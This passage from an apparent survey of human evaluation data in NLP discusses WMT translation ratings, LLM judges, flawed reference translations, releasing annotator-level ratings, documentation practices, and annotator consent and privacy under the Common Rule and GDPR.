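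Another explanation is that some developers have their system write several candidate translations and submit the one that a trained metric scores highest. That metric then overrates the system, because the translations were selected for scoring well on it. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that optimise for metrics, COMET-22's agreement by system rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's barely moved. This closed most of the gap by system. The overrating limits what developers can do with a metric built from released ratings, although the ratings themselves don't cause it. Once developers optimise for a metric, it needs to be checked against new human ratings.

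### LLM judges on 20 datasets

Translation has more released ratings than other tasks, so researchers who want to test LLM judges on a wider range of tasks have to gather ratings from many sources. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, combined 20 existing datasets, with more than 70,000 rated items in total, into JUDGE-BENCH, which covers translations, summaries, conversations, recipes, chains of reasoning, grammar and safety. They converted all the files to one format and kept the individual ratings where available.

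Eleven models then rated every item. Where the original annotation guidelines were available, the researchers used them as the prompt and added an instruction to answer only with an allowed label or score. Otherwise, they wrote a prompt from the paper's description. If a model refused or gave an invalid answer, they used a random rating instead.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and a rank correlation for scores. For comparison, they calculated how well a single annotator's ratings matched the group's combined ratings. The table gives some results for GPT-4o, the strongest model overall.

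| Dataset | GPT-4o | One annotator against the group |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2020, Chinese–English | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Conversations (Topical Chat, scores) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990, kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, the model matched the group better than a single person did, but on safety it agreed with people less often than chance. Averaged over datasets, GPT-4o reached 0.50 on scores and 0.28 on categories, and the best open-weight models were not far behind. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. All the models agreed with people more when rating human writing than when rating machine-written text, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use them to evaluate language systems. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing an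 LLM judge on human ratings of the same task before relying on it, which is possible only where someone has released such ratings.

They also found that the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. This is not a general rule, since Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the opposite on a set of summaries that both groups had rated.

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have not settled the question. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, tested four of them on WMT's ratings from 2023 and 2025 and on a private set from Apple. WMT had published three separate rounds of MQM ratings for each 2023 segment. When the researchers replaced one round at a time with a model's ratings, agreement within the group fell significantly in every case except Gemini 2.5 Flash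 on Chinese–English. Agreement among the human annotators was already below the level researchers usually accept as even tentatively reliable.

The models did worst on minor errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, human annotators' marks for these errors overlapped by 0.33, and no model exceeded 0.17. For major errors, the best models nearly matched people, with 0.43 against 0.45. As translation systems improve, minor errors increasingly decide which system is better.

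### Finding errors in the reference translations

Researchers can also use released ratings to check whether test material is sound. In its MQM campaigns, WMT has professionals rate the human reference translations along with the machine translations, rather than assuming the references are correct. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reanalysed these ratings for 2022 to 2024 and found where each reference ranked.

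| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
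| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

(Where two ranks are given, WMT had commissioned two references.) A human reference came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. The ranks are better evidence than the percentages, which depend on the length of the segments and the strictness of the annotators. The 86% for English–Chinese, for example, comes from a release in which three annotators marked each segment, and more annotators find more errors. There are also only three language pairs, and references vary with the translator, as the two German ones show. Still, a metric built on the assumption that the reference is the best possible translation will sometimes penalise a system for translating better than the reference.

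Kim and colleagues then tested metrics on flawed references. They scored the same translations against a clean reference and against one in which a language model had replaced the names of people or places. A translation should score higher against the clean reference, but XCOMET, a recent member of the COMET family, scored it higher against the one with wrong names 27% of the time, and MetricX-24 did so 23% of the time. chrF did so 98% of the time, which is hard to explain because it only matches characters, so the way the researchers made the altered references may have contributed. In a ranking of nine translation systems, wrong names changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems.

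For 2026, WMT stopped using references written from scratch. The available references were machine translations that people had corrected or that the organisers had selected and checked automatically. Correcting and checking them may remove some errors, but a metric that relies on such a reference may favour systems that translate like the one that produced it.

### Old outputs and missed errors

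Old ratings mostly describe the mistakes of old systems. A metric trained on them gets many examples of wrong words and garbled sentences but few of the faults typical of language models, such as adding commentary or answering in the wrong language. Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval on the 2024 error marks partly to cover the errors of newer systems. Rated examples of longer texts are also scarce, because most of WMT's ratings before 2025 apply to single sentences.

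JUDGE-BENCH results can change sharply with the year of the ratings. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of English–German translation was 0.63 for 2020 and 0.22 for 2023. The 2023 translations may have been better and therefore harder to tell apart. GPT-4o may also have been trained on the 2020 files. JUDGE-BENCH cannot separate these explanations.

The annotators also missed errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (*MQM Re-Annotation*, 2025) had professional translators review the error annotations on WMT's 2023 news translations. Even translators reviewing their own work added 30% more errors for Chinese–English and 41% more for English–German. Separate groups of annotators agreed more after this second pass, which suggests that the additions were mostly real errors.

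WMT's cheaper ESA marks may miss far more errors than experts' marks do. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 releases. On average, one expert found 47% of the errors that another expert had marked, while WMT's annotators found 12%. The experts followed more detailed guidelines, which explains part of the difference, but the gap remained for serious errors, at 65% and 27%. When Popov and colleagues put WMT's marks into an LLM judge's prompt as examples, the judge's overlap with the experts fell from 39.3 to 37.0, while carefully checked examples improved it.

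Their best judge, which combined three language models, scored 52.1 for overlap with the experts, while the experts scored 45.5 with one another. It cost about a twentieth as much as the experts, but they ranked pairs of translations more accurately, at 75% to the judge's 69%. An evaluation based only on the WMT marks might have penalized this judge for finding real errors.

### Many metrics on the same files

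If dozens of teams test on the same ratings, some will do well by luck or by choosing the years that suit them. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, checked four metrics and found serious problems with three. MoverScore and BaryScore had been reported to beat the older BERTScore, but they had been tested on different years of WMT data. When Chen and colleagues ran all three on the same years with the same underlying language model, the differences were small, and BERTScore was slightly ahead on the 2018 ratings.

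BaryScore's paper had also understated the performance of its competitor MoverScore, reporting a correlation of 0.698 on the 2015 ratings, whereas Chen and colleagues got 0.735. In another case, the developers had compared their metric with the wrong column of the file instead of the human scores, which raised its results by five points. The public files made both the selective testing and its correction possible.

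WMT's yearly contest offers better protection, since the ratings do not yet exist when teams enter, so no metric or language model can have memorised them. In 2026 teams had to submit their scores by 2 August, and the organisers expected the human judgements around September. Until then the contest website showed only agreement with simple automatic scores, as a check that files had uploaded correctly.

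This protection ends once the ratings are published. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report on a family of translation models, introduces an LLM judge called TransRubric. Its developers tested it on the 2026 ratings with the contest's own measures and copied the entrants' results from the organisers' findings. This was quick and inexpensive, but unlike the entrants, they could see the ratings first. They also use TransRubric to evaluate their own translation models, so they have a reason to want it to look good. They report that its scores vary much less than those of ten human annotators on 651 translations, but consistent scores can still be wrong, as they would be if a judge gave every translation 70.

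### Languages with few ratings

WMT has a large number of ratings, but they are spread unevenly across languages. The pooled DA data covers 41 translation directions, most of them into or out of English, and includes only four Indian languages. In the 2026 contest, some language pairs had no earlier ratings, so a metric had to apply what it had learned from other languages.

The most direct remedy is to collect and release new ratings. Ahsan and colleagues did so for translations from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages, including Kashmiri, Dogri and Sindhi, which have little presence online. They recruited professionals and freelancers, who had to score at least six out of ten on a reading test in the source language. After averaging and filtering, more than a million individual ratings became 221,941 rated translations. Metrics trained on this data agreed with people better than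 earlier metrics did on Indian languages, and the researchers published both the data and the metrics. For African languages, WMT's 2025 release added ratings of translations into Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. These are useful for testing, but they cover few texts compared with the Indian collection.

Even with more ratings in more languages, a metric's scores may not be comparable between languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that equally good translations received different scores in different languages. A developer who averages such scores over 20 languages may therefore rank systems differently than people would. The paper proposes adjusting each language's scores to a common distribution before averaging.

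## Choosing how much annotator detail to publish

Toral and colleagues could correct Microsoft's ratings for strict and lenient annotators because each score came with an annotator code. Many publishers leave these codes out. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail that a publisher can release.

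| Released for each item | What others can do with it | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One aggregated label, such as a mean or majority vote | Train and score systems against a single answer | Which items divided the annotators |
| Counts of each label | Find the divisive items and train a model to predict the split | Whether the same people dissent each time |
| Individual ratings with annotator codes | Measure agreement, correct for strictness, leave someone out | What kind of people the annotators were |
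| Individual ratings with codes and background, such as expertise or age | Compare groups of annotators | Anything the publisher did not ask |

Anyone can calculate a less detailed version of the annotations from a more detailed one, but not the reverse. However, publishing background information about annotators makes them easier to identify, so more detail is not always better.

### A tie that hides two opposite verdicts

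Suppose three experts and five crowdworkers rate one summary from system X and one from system Y on a scale from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 | Crowd 3 | Crowd 4 | Crowd 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.375 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.375 |

The experts rate system X 4.0 and system Y 3.0 on average, while the crowdworkers rate X 3.0 and Y 3.6. A file with only the overall means shows a tie. Publishing how many times each system received each rating would not reveal the disagreement, because both received three 4s and five 3s.

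With annotator codes, a reader can see that three people preferred X, three preferred Y and two saw no difference. To see that the split follows expertise, the reader also needs to know which annotators were experts. That information also lets readers choose how to weight the groups. The crowd has more influence on the overall mean because it is larger. If each group counted equally, X would score higher, at 3.5 to 3.3.

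### SummEval's experts and crowdworkers

A similar split occurred in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of rated summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written of 100 news articles, from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was close to zero. The researchers released the two sets of ratings separately, so later users could choose between them. For example, *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduces a metric for summaries, uses only the expert ratings.

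Narayanan used the two sets to test an LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5. Across the four qualities, its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer would probably adopt this judge after testing it against the experts' ratings but discard it after testing it against the crowdworkers'.

Neither a weak judge nor careless crowdworkers explains the results. Narayanan ran six versions of the judge model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

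The crowdworkers were also consistent with one another. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Narayanan then estimated each group's reliability, meaning how closely its average would match that of another group recruited in the same way. For coherence, the estimates were 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, both of which researchers would normally accept.

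The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary explained between 18% and 34% of the variance in the experts' average ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article, which explained 11% to 16% of their variance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers were therefore measuring something consistently, but their ratings were of little use for ranking summarisers.

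Narayanan could not identify the cause, because the groups differed in more than expertise. After their first round, the experts reviewed the ratings that were far apart, could see one another's scores, and could change their own. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works for any number of annotators). The crowdworkers had a single round and reached 0.49. The study covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt, and it does not establish that the experts were right.

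### Why other datasets could not support the same check

Narayanan looked for other resources to repeat the test on. The test requires several systems to compare and two identifiable groups of annotators who rated the same items, with each group's ratings kept separate. Of the 13 resources in the audit, only SummEval could be tested item by item.

| Resource | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| WMT translation ratings | Too few direct assessment ratings per segment, usually one or two, so only whole systems can be compared |
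| DICES-350 and DICES-990, on the safety of conversations | One system wrote all the responses |
| HANNA, PandaLM, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Only one group of annotators |
| ChaosNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another | Counts of labels without annotator codes |
| MT-Bench | Too few items, and no ratings on a scale |
| Chatbot Arena, JudgeBench and RewardBench | No separate groups rating the same items, and no ratings on a scale |

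Narayanan argues that publishers who merge their annotators' ratings destroy the evidence that the merging mattered. That is true of ChaosNLI, whose publishers kept only the counts. But most of the other resources failed the test because nobody had asked two groups to rate the same items, so a different release policy would not have helped. The DICES files are very detailed, and in DICES-350 all 123 annotators rated every conversation. They failed only because the test compares systems.

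Annotator codes are useful even when there is only one group of annotators. If one lenient person rates twenty comments, all twenty ratings share that leniency, so they contain less information than ratings from twenty different people. A significance test that treats them as independent will underestimate the uncertainty. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by simulating comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses altered at random.

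One study drew its human ratings from a Stanford dataset in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 social media comments. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches, but 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together. The second analysis was possible only because the dataset has a permanent code for each rater, which most evaluation datasets lack.

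### Disagreement as information

Publishing individual ratings is most useful for tasks on which sensible people differ, such as deciding whether a joke is offensive. Researchers who want to preserve these differences call their position perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may weigh annotators unequally but still produces one label per item, from a strong form, which models the full range of answers. Strong perspectivists need at least the count of each answer, and usually the individual ratings.

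Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how well majority votes represent individual annotators. In three datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, they calculated the majority label for each text and measured every annotator's agreement with it using Cohen's kappa. For joy, the majority vote matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators.

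Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these annotators may have been careless, so they checked whether agreement with the majority vote in the sentiment data varied by race, gender or politics. Agreement averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference, while the gaps by gender and politics were not significant. Majority voting therefore underrepresented Black annotators on average, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, much larger than the racial gap, so race is a weak predictor of how an individual rated.

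Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that publishers release individual ratings, add background information where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited annotators and assigned their work. People who use the ratings can then decide whether to merge them.

### When one answer is better

Many practical systems need a single answer. A company that removes hateful posts must apply its published policy, whatever its annotators personally think of a post. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation, because annotators apply a belief prescribed by the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, the researcher surveys what people believe. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate and object mainly to datasets whose creators never chose between them.

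They illustrated the difference by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss's kappa (agreement above chance) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

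In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines made people agree on a subjective task, while a short definition did not. This doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech well, since a bad rule can also produce agreement. Publishers of prescriptive datasets should release their guidelines so that others can dispute them.

Individual ratings are useful for prescriptive tasks too. If annotators disagree despite detailed guidelines, either someone misapplied a rule or the rule has a gap, and annotator codes help readers tell which. An adjudicated label, one settled by an expert or through discussion, can be published next to the ratings it replaced. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends releasing both and reporting how a system scores against each, so readers can see how much the result depends on merging the ratings.

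### Separating mistakes from real differences

A dataset that includes every rating also includes the annotators' mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. Fatigue or a badly designed interface can also make annotators disagree.

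*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate error from real variation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. All four later judged whether each of the 1,933 labels and its reason made sense, without knowing who had written it. An answer that its own annotator rejects is probably a mistake, while one that its annotator still accepts may be a valid reading that others did not share. The method is labour-intensive, requiring 7,732 extra judgements for 500 items.

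Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use judgements like these to ask whether a task has one right answer. They model the chance that person k accepts the label that person i gave to item j:

log-odds of acceptance = baseline + effect of i + effect of k + effect of j + effect of the pair (i, k)

If most of the variation comes from the items, some items are hard for everyone, and a single answer is reasonable. If most of it comes from the people, or from pairs who regularly accept each other's labels, the annotators probably hold different but stable views. Researchers cannot fit this model to averages or counts.

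Whether errors vary more across items or across annotators also depends on the definition of error. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, errors varied more across items than across annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When they defined it as a label that the annotator later rejected, the standard deviation was 1.19 across annotators and only 0.05 across items. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

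The right choice can differ within one evaluation. Narayanan estimated the reliability of a single expert in SummEval at 0.90 for factual consistency and 0.45 for relevance. Whether a summary contradicts its article usually has an answer, but people can reasonably differ on which facts matter most. One adjudicated label is therefore defensible for consistency, while the spread of ratings for relevance is part of the result. By the same reasoning, single answers suit tasks such as transcribing speech or applying a written policy, and individual ratings suit judgements of humour, offence or the quality of a story.

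### Predicting individual annotators

Perspectivists also argue that individual ratings make better training data. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, test this by having teams predict disagreement instead of a single label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest contest, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference between sentences. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator would choose, or both.

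Publishing only an average can hide disagreement among annotators. For example, four annotators rated the similarity in meaning of "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean of 1.25 suggests that they found the questions mildly similar, but none of them gave a mild positive rating.

The three leading teams predicted each annotator's label and then added up the predictions to get the distribution. This suggests that individual ratings help even when the goal is to predict the whole group. But predicting individuals remained hard. On irony, where the data came from 506 annotators, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training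 data, so the contest did not test predictions for new annotators.

The winning team, Opt-ICL, showed a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier ratings, which greatly improved the results. Adding the annotators' demographic details made almost no difference, though another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where models of individual annotators match and sometimes beat models trained on majority votes, and the gains often come from learning how particular people rate rather than what their demographic group has in common.

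Publishing individual ratings doesn't guarantee that models will represent everyone equally well. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets, using only the annotators' ratings and the texts. The methods were less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of the squared range of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would increase a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings a person had contributed did not significantly affect accuracy.

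The evidence is therefore stronger for publishing annotator codes than for publishing demographic details. Codes let users correct for annotators' strictness, run sound significance tests and model individual annotators. Demographic details are needed to check whether a dataset underrepresents a group, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, but they improve predictions less reliably. Publishers who combine experts and crowdworkers should also label which annotators were which, because the label reveals little about the person and, in SummEval, the distinction completely changed the result.

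### What has to accompany the ratings

SummEval's paper is a good model for what to publish alongside the ratings, because it reports most of what a user needs.

| Detail | Why it matters | In SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | They can change agreement more than the choice of annotators does | Written definitions of the four qualities |
| Scale | People disagree more on finer scales | 1 to 5, where 5 is best |
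| Order and grouping | Earlier items and fatigue affect later ratings | Sets of five summaries, in random order for each annotator, each set including the reference |
| Recruitment | It shows whom the ratings represent | Crowdworkers in three English-speaking countries with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate |
| Revisions | Annotators who see other ratings may move towards them | Experts could revise their scores in a second round |
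| Pay | People may rush to earn more | About $12 an hour for crowdworkers |

Researchers often omit the rules they used to filter annotators or ratings. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a 2022 count in which only 7 of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

Filtering can make ratings look more reliable than they are. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which contain ratings of chatbot answers, include only the three annotators who agreed most out of as many as five. Suppose five people rate an answer 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The three closest ratings are 3, 3 and 4, which span one point instead of four, so readers will think that the annotators nearly agreed. A publisher can avoid this by leaving the rejected ratings in the file, marked as rejected and with a reason, so that users can choose whether to apply the filter.

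### Datasheets and the time they take

Several templates help publishers record these details. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018, in which the creators of a language dataset describe whose language it contains and who annotated it. In the same year, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which the creators of any kind of dataset explain why and how they built it and what others should use it for. Both templates cover a whole dataset, so they may leave out what an annotator saw on screen during a particular experiment.

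*The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) draws on both to provide a form for a single human evaluation. The form has 29 questions about the experiment, including the systems, the sample, the annotators, quality checks and ethics approval. It has 17 more for each quality the annotators rated, covering details such as the exact definition they saw and the size of the scale. The form covers most of the details that Belz's ReproHum project later failed to find in published papers.

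Participants in a 2021 shared task on repeating human evaluations, along with the original researchers, filled in an early version of the form. This made it easy for the organisers to compare each original study with its repeat and look for causes of different results. Most users found the form straightforward but struggled with some questions, such as the one about the sample's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real difference).

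Their main complaint was the time it took. An evaluation with four qualities, like SummEval, requires 29 + 4 × 17 = 97 answers, many of them repetitive because researchers usually use the same scale for every quality. Shimorina and Belz called this a "considerable overhead" and observed that, because it mostly benefits later researchers, few people will complete the form unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter version that would take half the effort.

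Completing the form adds less work if researchers do it before the experiment, as Shimorina and Belz intended, because they have to make most of these decisions then anyway. Researchers who don't have time for the form can still publish the instructions, a screenshot of the rating page and the script that filtered the ratings. These files already exist when the study ends, and they contain much of the same information.

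## Obtaining annotators' consent and protecting their identity

A file with annotator codes shows how particular people rated particular texts, and it may also include their backgrounds. Nobody can withdraw the file once others have copied it, so before the first rating, its publishers have to agree with annotators on what will become public.

### What to tell people before they rate

Before consenting, annotators need to know that their ratings will be public, which facts about them will appear beside the ratings, and how long the file will stay online. They also need to know whether companies may use the file, for example to train models, and what happens if they change their mind. The consent form should state that the publisher can delete its own copy of the ratings but not copies that others have downloaded.

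The group with the two summarisers could write:

> We will publish your ratings on the internet, where anyone can download them free of charge. We plan to keep them there permanently. The file will show a random number instead of your name, the score you gave each summary, any comments you write and, if you agree below, your age band (18–34, 35–54, or 55 and over). It will not show your name, your email address, your account number or the times at which you worked.
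>
> Other people and companies may use the file for any lawful purpose, including training AI systems that they sell. We will not be able to stop them.
>
> Someone who knows that you took part might be able to work out which ratings are yours. Please do not write anything in a comment that could identify you or anyone else.
>
> If you change your mind before 1 March, write to us and we will delete your ratings before we publish. You will keep your pay. After that date we can remove your ratings from our copy, but not from copies that other people already have.
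>
> ☐ I agree to take part and to the publication of my ratings.
>
> ☐ I also agree to the publication of my age band. (You will earn the same if you leave this box empty.)

The withdrawal deadline falls before publication because annotators can't fully withdraw their data afterward. The second box lets people rate summaries without revealing their age. The group should also decide which fields to publish before it recruits anyone, since adding one later would mean contacting every annotator again for consent.

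### When ethics review applies

In the United States, most university research on human subjects has to go before an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board. The federal regulation that requires this, the Common Rule, binds institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person *about whom* a researcher either obtains information by interacting with them and then uses or analyses it, or obtains private information that identifies them. A rating comes from the annotator, but it is less clear that it is information about the annotator.

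Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, describe a general view among language researchers that those who pay crowdworkers fairly have no further ethical duties. They think this view is too simple, and they found that only 14 of 703 papers using crowdworkers mentioned an ethics review. Annotators may reveal their mood when they label emotions, or their politics when they label hate speech. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform behind most of those papers, also gives researchers each worker's ID and the time they spent on a task. Shmueli and colleagues count the ID as identifying information, so researchers who store it need at least an initial review by an ethics board. Many annotation projects would qualify for an exemption, but only the board can grant one.

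Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that many annotators should be treated as workers, not human subjects. Researchers who label data themselves are not considered to be experimenting on themselves, so crowdworkers who do the same job should not be considered subjects either. Otherwise, every laboratory assistant who supplies information to a colleague would be a human subject, a conclusion Kaushik and colleagues call absurd. They would protect annotators who are workers through employment and workplace rules instead. Other crowdworkers clearly are subjects, such as those in a study that asked each person to write seven truths and seven lies and then analysed deception by age and gender.

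This distinction is convincing for a team that only uses the labels, but not for one that also publishes annotator codes, as Kaushik and colleagues recognise. They describe several teams that collected texts from crowdworkers, trained models on them, and released the data with a code for each worker. Geva and colleagues later used such files to study the workers, training models to predict which worker had written a given text. Because the first teams interacted with the workers without studying them, and Geva's team studied them without any interaction, neither necessarily needed review, although a single team doing both would have.

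Kaushik and colleagues want to close this loophole by adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule. A team would then need approval before collecting data that it planned to publish and that others could use to study the annotators, even if the data contained no names. Even without this change, a team planning such a release has good reason to consult its board, because the team cannot know what later users will analyse.

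### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to a person who is or could be identified. Data are pseudonymous if linking them to a particular person requires additional information, such as a list matching codes to names, that the holder keeps separately and protects. They remain personal data as long as someone could use that information to trace the person. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, from which nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

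An annotator code is usually a pseudonym. If a publisher keeps a list linking annotator 17 to an account on a crowdworking platform, so that it can handle payments and requests to withdraw, annotator 17's ratings are personal data in the publisher's hands. Destroying the list may not make the ratings anonymous, because the platform has its own records and the annotator's comments or background may identify them. Researchers often call such files "anonymised", but a promise to replace names with random numbers is easier to keep than a promise of anonymity.

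In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymous data are not always personal data for every recipient. Much depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify anyone. The case concerned comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes instead of names. The court also held that the agency's duty to inform the commenters depended on whether the agency itself, which held the key to the codes, could identify them. The ruling may make it easier to share ratings with a single partner. It is less helpful for a public release, because some people who download the file may know the annotators.

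The court also treated opinions as information relating to the people who hold them. An annotator's judgement that a joke is offensive would seem to qualify, whatever its status under the Common Rule. The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, and researchers most want to publish several of these details about annotators. They usually rely on explicit consent to do so.

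### How an identity leaks

The easiest mistake is to publish the platform's own IDs. As Shmueli and colleagues recount, Lease and colleagues discovered in 2013 that Mechanical Turk's 14-character worker IDs also identified the same people's accounts elsewhere on Amazon. A web search for an ID could lead to the worker's product reviews, and from there to a name. One 2015 paper printed worker IDs in a chart. Replacing each ID with a random number prevents people from tracing workers this way. Scrambling the IDs with a standard formula is not enough, because anyone with a list of real IDs can apply the same formula to each and look for matches.

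Identifying details are harder to remove from free-text comments. An annotator may mention an employer or a village, which a program that searches for email addresses will miss. Writing style can also identify people. Geva's models, for example, linked texts to their authors.

Traits that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose a publisher describes 40 annotators by gender (two options), age band (four) and region (five), which makes 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 possible groups. If the annotators fall into the groups at random, each has a (39/40)³⁹, or about 37%, chance of being the only one in their group.

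| Traits published | Possible groups | Average group size | Annotators expected to be alone in their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age band, region | 40 | 1 | About 15 |
| Gender, age band | 8 | 5 | About 0.2 |
| None | 1 | 40 | 0 |

If an annotator is the only member of her demographic group, someone who knows she took part can identify her, though a stranger who doesn't know who took part cannot. For example, a colleague may know that a certain woman in her sixties from the north did the work. If only one row fits her description, the colleague can find her code and every rating she gave. Dropping region would typically leave the colleague with about five candidates.

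Sharing the same listed traits with four other annotators may not keep a person's answers private. If all five rated a post about immigration as harmless, a colleague who knows she is in the group learns her answer without knowing which row is hers. Annotators also aren't spread evenly across groups. On a platform with mostly young workers, a woman in her sixties may be the only person in her group, even if there are only eight groups. A publisher therefore has to count the people in each group before release, then merge age bands or blank out traits wherever a group is too small.

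### Two datasets that publish backgrounds

Two well-known datasets publish annotators' backgrounds on purpose, because their creators wanted to know how different people judge chatbots.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and scored the models' responses. They earned £9 an hour. The release links every score to the participant's survey answers.

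*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The researchers set quotas so they could compare groups of annotators. For the smaller of the dataset's two parts, with 350 conversations, they aimed for 120 annotators in the United States, 10 for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They recruited 123, who each rated every conversation on 16 safety questions. They later excluded 19 from their analysis for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. For the larger part, 173 annotators in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 people rating each one.

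| | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Background questions in the survey | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, marital status, English, countries of birth and residence, and a description of one's values | Gender, transgender identity, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, native language, disability, other minority groups |
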